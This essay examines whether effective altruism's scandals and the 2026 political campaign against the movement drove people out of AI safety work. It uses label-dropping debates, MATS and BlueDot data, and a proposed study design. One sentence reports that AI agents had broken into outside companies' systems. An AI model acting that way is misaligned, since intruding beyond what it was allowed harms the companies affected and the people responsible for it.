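A week after the post about Anthropic, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, announced in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (2025) that, unlike the Amodeis, he still identified as an effective altruist and not as "EA adjacent". People use that phrase when they share the movement's ideas or friends but don't claim membership. He condemned the fraud at FTX and called it a good reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons. But he did not see what it had to do with the idea that people should look for the most effective ways to do good and then act on them. A reader who agreed hoped a few more prominent people would say the same, "if they think it isn't an outdated term".

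Yarrow, another forum user, left the movement in a long reply. Yarrow had joined when Giving What We Can had a few hundred members on Facebook and talked only about global poverty. In a student group between about 2015 and 2017, poverty was still the main focus and AI was a minor topic. By 2025, Yarrow thought, the movement mostly believed that artificial general intelligence would bring either apocalypse or utopia within about ten years. Yarrow put the chance of such AI before 2030 at well under 0.1%, accused members of humiliating people who disagreed, and no longer felt any affinity with them.

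Yarrow also wrote that this change had nothing to do with FTX. Yarrow describes years in effective altruism but no work on AI risk, so the reply should not be counted as a loss to AI safety. The reply predicted that effective altruism would lose credibility over the next five years as its forecasts failed. So far the movement has had nearly the opposite problem. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for slower development, and the movement's most powerful enemy was a government that considered their warnings a hoax.

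### Why people drop the name

Outsiders readily suggest that people drop the name out of shame over FTX. TIME, for example, explained the Amodeis' reserve by noting that the label became a "lightning rod" after Bankman-Fried's fraud. Well-known AI safety researchers who give shame as their own reason are much harder to find, though this may only mean that people who are ashamed of an association prefer not to write about it. Nanda condemned the fraud but refused to drop the name, which shows that condemning it doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

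Professional caution is easier to document. A commenter on the post about Anthropic wrote that many people in AI and technology think badly of effective altruism, partly because of Bankman-Fried and partly because they wrongly believe that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on the movement's behalf. Investors had spread that belief in 2023. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone outside the movement thinks about it, apart from critics acting in bad faith, and guessed that at most about 20% of people in technology had heard of it. He thought evasive answers confirmed the critics' claims, and that someone who had really left should admit they had belonged and explain what changed.

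Other people disagree with the movement about AI, but for different reasons. Yarrow thought it worried far too much about powerful AI arriving soon. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that it has grown too close to the companies building such AI and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead. Holly Elmore left with a similar complaint. Some members who stayed want the movement to distance itself from these companies. When one called for this on the EA Forum, another objected, as he had in other disputes, that such a loose movement can't be expected to take a position. The reply was that its main organisations could still act, for instance by turning Anthropic away from conferences and no longer listing its jobs on 80,000 Hours.

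A fourth group doesn't object to effective altruism but no longer needs it, like the people in Matt Reardon's essay who now say only that they work on AI safety. On the EA Forum, one person who follows the field in Australia and New Zealand estimated that about three-quarters of the people entering it there did not come from effective altruism, and so had no label to give up.

Someone who dropped the name out of caution might take it up again once it becomes safer to use, while someone who dropped it because they disagree with the movement would not. Neither prediction has had a fair test, because the name became riskier to use in 2026.

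### The attacks of September 2026

That month Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for slower AI development, and Dario Amodei's warnings also drew attention. AI agents had recently broken into the systems of outside companies. President Trump responded that fears of AI were a hoax, and the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, included groups linked to effective altruism in what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", Scribner reports.

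*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. According to Forlini, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the armed forces into submission.

About a week later, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, report that a political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser does not work for the White House, although eNCA and others have called the document a White House memo. It claims that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts shrimp before families and foreigners before citizens. It names Dario Amodei as one of the network's builders and calls his family's ties to it "The Anthropic knot". It also lists things likely to offend conservatives, such as veganism, abortion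 and legal protections for digital minds, without directly tying them to Amodei.

The administration objected to what members of the movement believed about AI and to the regulation they wanted. The reported attacks do not depend on any new scandal. The memo mentions Bankman-Fried, but his exchange had failed almost four years earlier. Fran had published her account of harassment at CEA that February, but reports of the campaign do not mention it.

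Using the name nevertheless became riskier. In August, a researcher applying to advise the Pentagon could have mentioned an effective altruism fellowship at some risk of mild disapproval. By October, the department had publicly called the movement the opposite of Americanism. If she deleted the fellowship from her CV that month, her decision would be very weak evidence that she was reacting to FTX or sexual misconduct. Anyone counting people who dropped the name therefore needs to know when they dropped it.

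AI risk remained a public concern even as the effective altruist label became unpopular. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Forlini observes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. This gave people in AI policy a strong reason to talk about the danger without mentioning where they had first heard of it. Pressure also came from outside Trump's camp. One Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

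Anthropic's earlier denials gave it little protection. Trump's allies targeted Dario Amodei partly because of his politics and his warnings about AI, and changing the label could not have changed those. The denials didn't persuade critics from another direction either. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization" and fears that its IPO will bring the movement billions of dollars.

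Some people defended the movement by name. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) answered the Pentagon's post by pointing to the lives that GiveWell's charities are expected to save. He also cited The Economist's finding that most people who know what effective altruism stands for support it. But Olvera, writing the same month, thought much of the movement was not speaking up.

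### Has the movement recovered?

CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, thinks the attention has helped. "We're on an up right now," he told eNCA in November 2026, after what the article calls several difficult years. He pointed to attendance at the EA Global conference in New York in mid-October and said people were now curious about effective altruism.

Some evidence supports this. Average satisfaction among members had nearly returned to its 2022 level by the end of 2024. Singer says The Economist put effective altruism on its cover in October 2026 as "this century's biggest idea". Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended a conference, told eNCA that the movement's interest in AI had put him off a little at first, but that he now thought he had been "totally wrong".

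However, Robinson runs the organisation that puts on the conference, and eNCA gives no attendance figure to compare with earlier years. The movement's last full survey also drew far fewer respondents than the one before it. Some anger over Bankman-Fried's fraud also remains. Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who ran his hedge fund and was among those convicted over the fraud. It did so "against considerable uproar", according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026).

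An effective altruism conference could be full even if AI safety researchers had not begun using the name again, because newcomers drawn by the news about AI could replace older members who no longer come. Organisers could find out by asking registrants whether they work in AI safety, when they last attended, and whether they would describe themselves to an employer as effective altruists.

### What dropping the name gains and costs

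AI safety groups that don't use the effective altruist name can recruit people whom it would put off. Forlini reports that 70% of respondents to the movement's 2024 survey leaned left and almost 69% were men. A conservative engineer might take an AI safety course but avoid effective altruism groups. Campaigners who drop the name also gain allies. PauseAI accepts anyone who wants a pause, including artists angry about their work and people afraid of losing their jobs, whether or not they share effective altruism's philosophy.

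The name also exposes people to unusual scrutiny. One commenter in the Anthropic discussion who had tried to fill leadership posts in effective altruism said that a fair number of candidates had declined, for reasons such as not wanting people on the EA Forum to pick over their personal lives. A community that demands complete candour may end up with leaders who enjoy attention and few who are shy, even though most of its candidates are shy.

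The person or group that drops the name gets most of the benefit, while other people share the harm. Several commenters on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* made this argument. Effective altruism supplies organisations with staff, money and contacts. If the people who benefit never mention where these came from, others will underestimate how useful the community is and support it less.

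A made-up example shows how dropping the name could leave everyone worse off. Suppose 100 researchers rely on the same conferences and career advice. Each researcher who drops the name gains 5 points from easier dealings with employers and officials, but also weakens support for these shared services, so that all 100 researchers lose 0.1 points each. Since the gain of 5 exceeds the researcher's own loss of 0.1, all of them drop the name. Each then gains 5 points but loses 100 × 0.1 = 10, ending up 5 points worse off than if nobody had dropped it.

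The result depends on how much the field still needs the community. If the others lost less than 0.05 points from each departure, everyone would be better off. That could happen if most newcomers now reach AI safety by other routes, as the estimate for Australia and New Zealand suggests they do there. Anthropic may also have given back what it took. One commenter pointed to its safety research and its early investors' gains, and another guessed in 2025 that shares held by people aligned with the movement could be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more.

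That fortune creates a conflict of interest, which makes candour more important. A safety group that hopes for a donation from Anthropic's founders has a reason to criticise OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, or to slant its policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. Groups might hold back criticism even if the donors would never punish them for it. A legislator who doesn't know about the connection can't allow for it. One commenter suggested a barrier between funders with a stake in Anthropic and the people who decide on grants. Without safeguards, the commenter thought, effective altruists would have to prove that their advice was untainted.

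Some members hoped that shared principles would prevent such problems, since effective altruists often warn each other about bias and self-deception. The same commenter compared this hope to trusting a flu vaccine as though it were a measles vaccine. Shared principles may help, but the conduct of several effective altruists at FTX had already shown that they don't reliably protect people from the influence of large amounts of money. Leaving the community could remove even that weak protection, because colleagues who no longer share its norms have less standing to object when someone breaks them. People can also lose a norm while keeping the label, as Open Philanthropy did when it began retreating from radical openness long before it changed its name.

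The strongest complaint against Anthropic's leaders was about the impression they gave of the company. They could have avoided it by giving the answer the forum post suggested, "yes, many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles". A commenter who thought companies should be wary of declaring allegiance to any movement distinguished between a company that happens to be full of Mormons and one that calls itself a Mormon company. Similarly, Amodei could have acknowledged the effective altruists on her staff and still refused the label for Anthropic and for herself.

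## Whether fewer people worked on AI safety as a result

AI safety has grown since 2022 by every published count. This could have happened whether the scandals drove out nobody or dozens of people whom newcomers quickly outnumbered.

### How many people work in the field

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the number of full-time AI safety workers at about 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy and other work. The author listed organisations, guessed how many people at each worked on AI safety, and revised the guesses when readers objected. One correction cut the figure for the forecasting group Epoch from 10 to 4. A recount using a similar method in September 2025 gave a total of about 1,100, including nearly 500 in non-technical work.

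Some of that growth comes from changes in how people were counted. In 2022 a reader pointed out that Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed only five relevant people, one of whom was already counted under another centre. The 2025 figure for Leverhulme was 25, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The 2025 list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and omits many researchers who work on safety at universities or companies without belonging to a safety organisation.

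Later estimates are higher but were published without a method. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* puts the number of full-time workers at about 2,000. An interview that BlueDot Impact published in October 2026 put the number of people "trying to make AI go well" at two to three thousand. Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS, has mentioned 2,000 to 4,000. Part of the increase from 1,100 probably comes from defining the field more broadly.

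### Why growth does not settle the question

Suppose a field of 600 people grows by 20% a year. After three years it has 600 × 1.2³, or about 1,037 people. If scandals drive out 30 people at the start and growth continues at the same rate, it has 570 × 1.2³, or about 985.

In the second case, an observer would see that the field had grown by 64% in three years and could easily conclude that the scandals had done no harm. The missing 52 people are about 5% of the total, and counting Apart Research twice could hide most of them.

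People who never start working in the field are just as hard to detect. If nobody leaves but bad publicity cuts growth from 20% to 18% a year, the field reaches about 986 people after three years, almost the same as if 30 had left at once. After ten years, the slower growth would have left the field 15% smaller, compared with 5% for the early departures. Early departures could also slow growth if the people who left would have trained others.

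### Applications and places

MATS has published better figures on its applicants than anyone has on AI safety workers. The table combines data from two MATS publications, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) and *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026). The share of women is calculated only from applicants whose gender MATS counted, who made up between 54% and 62% of each group.

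| Programme | Completed applications | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | Not collected |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 29% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 31% |

Applications rose by 87% between the summers of 2024 and 2026, or about 37% a year. Other growth figures are higher. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, gave 70% a year for MATS and cited a figure from BlueDot that its applications were multiplying by 4.7 each year. Transformer reported a roughly twentyfold rise at MATS over three years, or about 170% a year. Either applications grew much faster before 2024 or these figures measure different things. None of them suggests that the scandals left MATS short of applicants.

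Application counts exaggerate the number of new people. In summer 2026, 569 applicants, about 26% of the total, had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). A person who is rejected three times and then gives up still adds three applications to the count, which makes the field look more popular than it is.

The size of the workforce depends more on the number of places than on the number of applicants. MATS made about 120 offers in summer 2026, one for every 18 applicants. Pivotal Research, which runs a similar fellowship, usually accepts about 3% of applicants. If the harassment reports had put 200 people off applying to MATS that summer, it could still have filled every place. The field would have lost something only if some of those 200 were better than the people who took the places. 80,000 Hours suspects that the most capable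 newcomers are the easiest to discourage, which would make such a loss more likely, but nobody has tested this.

A scandal can shrink the workforce more directly by removing the funding or mentors that places in the field depend on. The collapse of FTX took away grants. The loss of an experienced researcher might also reduce the number of places, because MATS cannot take more fellows than its mentors can supervise.

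### People who trained in 2022

The most useful career data come from a course that began before FTX failed. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows 342 people accepted that year. Their applications included a CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience and their career plans. BlueDot judged that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for each person online and sent a survey, and found 123 (36%) working on AI safety roughly full time.

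This is stronger evidence than a survey alone because the online search also covers people who no longer answer the community's emails. The FTX collapse, the articles on harassment and the OpenAI board crisis all happened between the two checks, and nearly seven times as many of the group were in the field at the second check as at the first.

BlueDot describes the other 105 as people who were not yet working in the field when they applied. If that is literally true, all 18 of the original workers were still working in the field two years later. But BlueDot may have calculated 105 by subtracting 18 from 123, in which case a few of the 18 could have left and more newcomers could have made up the difference.

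BlueDot counted 85 people among the 105 who had wanted to work on AI safety when they applied, and 20 who had not. It gives no such breakdown for the 219 who were not in the field in 2024, though some of them surely wanted to be. If the scandals turned away any of the course's participants, they are among the 219, who also include people who could not find a job and people who took the course only out of curiosity.

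MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who responded, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who did so independently, and only 1.4% were working to make AI more capable. The response rate was 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. The share of alumni still in the field could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't respond had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed. The true figure is presumably nearer 90%.

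Later figures look as good and have similar weaknesses. MATS advertises that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. A survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, of whom between 83% and 100% in each cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation. MATS (2026) warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper limit.

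### Other reasons people leave, stay or arrive

Jobs in AI safety are scarce for beginners. MATS found that within five months of the programme, 61% of one group were working full time on AI safety, 22% were doing related work, and 17% had no job. A commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* described employers who receive 300 to 500 applications for each post and turn away people nearly as good as the one they hire. Some of these people eventually take other work because they need an income. Kidd has noted that someone rejected by Google can apply to other large technology companies, while AI safety has few alternative employers.

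AI may be making this worse. After 23 interviews with employers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that automation was raising the standard people had to meet. A promising researcher who could have found a junior post in 2023 might not find one in 2026, for reasons unrelated to anyone's misconduct.

Pay at AI companies draws people away from universities and non-profits. Transformer reports that the average stipend for a computer science doctorate is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The gap is smaller for established staff. Kidd found that the salaries American AI safety and effective altruist non-profits must disclose for their best-paid people clustered around $178,000 in 2023. People who move to a company may still work on safety, and many of the researchers who left OpenAI continued similar work at Anthropic. But two of the MATS alumni who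 told the programme they now worked on AI capabilities were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the underlying models.

Researchers also disagree over what to work on. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a model do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided", and Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its own work on the subject. A researcher who had spent three years on it might reasonably change topic, or decide that the field was making too little progress to justify three more years.

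Some of the MATS alumni had doubts of this kind. One planned to finish a project and then decide whether to leave technical research for something like grantmaking. Another had applied for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and was beginning to doubt that they could make a difference. A third came away from MATS feeling out of place in the community and lost some interest. No one mentioned a scandal in the published comments, but MATS did not ask about scandals, and the third person could have felt this way for almost any reason.

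Interest in AI drew people into AI safety while the scandals may have driven others away. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* argues that years of courses, conferences and student groups had produced a pool of people who cared about AI safety, and that many of them began working on it from 2022 because the public had noticed AI and there was more useful work to do. ChatGPT was released so soon after the FTX collapse that an annual headcount cannot separate their effects, and a sharp rise in recruits could easily have hidden a moderate loss of people.

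More detailed records could distinguish these causes, because each should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Scandal | Exits rise after November 2022 or February 2023, mostly among people close to the communities. Harassment reports have a larger effect on women. |
| Company pay | People leave for better-paid company jobs whether or not they belonged to the communities. |
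| Too few jobs | People leave after several rejections or at the end of a grant, and return if someone offers them a post. |
| Different priorities | People move to another part of AI safety or to campaigning, and had argued for the change beforehand. |
| Doubt about research | Exits cluster in research areas with disappointing results. |
| Public interest in AI | Entry grows fastest among people with no earlier link to the communities. |

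The timing of an exit would not be enough to show that a scandal caused it. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes Rachel, who took a semester off university to study AI safety, decided research was not for her, and worked as a web developer for a while. She later founded The Curve, a conference on AI. Anyone whose records ended while she was a web developer would have counted her as an exit, and if the records had ended in early 2023, they might have attributed her departure to the FTX scandal.

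### Whether newcomers replaced the people who left

Some routes into AI safety outside effective altruism predate the scandals. *AI safety university groups* counted 16 student groups with substantial AI safety programmes in 2022, a figure its author raised to about 30 that November, compared with more than 80 effective altruist groups at the time. Students were therefore already beginning to organise separately around AI before the collapse of FTX gave them a reason to.

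These routes have since grown much larger. BlueDot had over 2,000 graduates from its AI safety courses when it wrote *Who we are*, and now claims to have trained more than 7,000 people, though the later figure includes biosecurity. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people through a fellowship it started in early 2025. Olvera writes that many people now join because they care about AI and have no particular interest in effective altruism.

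One newcomer described such a route in the comments on the overview of talent pipelines. The newcomer worked for an ordinary grantmaker, saw a Coefficient Giving vacancy on LinkedIn, applied and was rejected. The rejection letter contained no advice on what to do next, but a university classmate who happened to work there sent some links, and the newcomer went on to complete a BlueDot course. The newcomer thought there was very little chance of any of this happening without the classmate.

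MATS's selection records give a broader test of whether outsiders can get in. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) counts applicants as successful if at least one research group ranked them. If one successful and one unsuccessful applicant are picked at random, the number of types of AI safety activity each has taken part in identifies the successful one 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement with MATS's own ordering of AI risks does so 64.6% of the time. Among the fifth of applicants who agreed most, 15.1% were successful, compared with 3.8% of those who agreed least.

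MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage. A woman who left one of those organisations after a dispute with her manager might have the right skills and views but lack such a reference.

These routes still depend partly on the communities' money, since Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot as well as MATS.

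Newcomers have been harder to find for senior posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, based on about three years of writing about hiring, found a strong supply of young researchers and a shortage of senior ones who could supervise them. The overview of talent pipelines describes similar gaps in management, communications and information security. Many organisations want staff who know both their profession and AI safety, and each takes years to learn. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience in other professions said that entering the field was the most complicated career change they had made.

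If the scandals drove out someone who had been supervising research since 2018 and two new graduates joined, the headcount would rise, but the graduates would need supervision from her remaining colleagues. The shortage of experienced supervisors isn't evidence that senior people left because of the scandals, since any field that doubles in size in a few years will be short of people with ten years' experience. But it does make each such departure a greater loss than a headcount would indicate.

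Formal qualifications are a poor substitute measure, partly because someone with a new physics doctorate may know nothing about AI safety. The share of MATS applicants with doctorates rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26, then apparently fell to 8% the following summer. The percentages for that last group add up to only 75%, so the fall probably reflects missing answers or a change to the form.

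The share of women among MATS applicants has risen in every programme since the first count. Women were about as likely as men to meet the mentors' standard, doing slightly better in two of the four programmes and slightly worse in the other two, differences that could easily be due to chance. Over roughly the same years, the share of women in the effective altruism survey fell, which may be because the field now recruits women by other routes. But the first MATS count came almost two years after TIME's article on harassment. If women stopped applying in 2023 and came back later, these figures would show only the recovery. A rising share of women among applicants also doesn't show whether women who were already in the field stayed.

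### A study that could answer the question

BlueDot's 2022 course would be a good starting point for tracking who left AI safety work, because the organisers recorded participants' jobs and plans before the scandals. Researchers could add people from MATS, conference registrations and grant applications from the same year. They would need everyone's permission and would have to fix the list in advance so that people who left the field stayed on it.

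Researchers would then sort people by how close they had been to the communities before November 2022. Someone who lived in a group house, attended effective altruist conferences and depended on a community grant would be in the close group. Someone who took the same course after hearing about it in a university laboratory might be in the more distant group. Researchers should match each person in the close group with someone in the other group of similar age, experience, research area, country and gender, and with equally firm plans to work on AI safety. Otherwise the close group might stay longer just because its members had cared more from the start.

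Each year the researchers would record separately whether people still called themselves effective altruists, took part in the community, had the same employer and worked on AI safety. Suppose the share of people leaving the field each year rose from 6% before the scandals to 12% afterwards in the close group, and from 5% to 8% in the other group. The difference between the two rises, 3 percentage points, would be the estimated effect of being close to the communities. This would probably understate the scandals' total effect, because the other group read the same news.

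Finding out why people left would require interviews. Interviewers should first ask each person to describe their career since 2022, and raise the scandals only if the person does not. People who stayed should answer the same questions. If they mention FTX as often as those who left, FTX distressed people without necessarily causing them to leave. Interviewers should come from outside the field, since a woman who left because of a prominent researcher has little reason to confide in his friends. Kidd prefers independent evaluations of AI safety programmes to internal ones, although he thinks it would be hard to hire evaluators who know the field well enough.

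Even a careful study would struggle to detect a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between exit rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. To distinguish an exit rate of 20% from one of 10%, the study needs about 196 people in each group. That would take in practically the whole field as it stood in 2022, if the estimate of 400 is right. To distinguish 15% from 10%, it needs about 680 in each, more people than there were. If the scandals drove out one worker in twenty, comparing exit rates would probably miss it, and the researchers would have to rely on what people told them.

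The pool of potential entrants was far larger. Thousands of students joined an effective altruist or AI safety group around 2022, and some of their universities had only an effective altruist group. If the scandals put students off, the number going into AI safety should have fallen at those universities after November 2022, relative to universities that also had a separate AI safety group. The comparison would need several earlier years of data, because the separate groups may have started at universities that already sent many students into the field.
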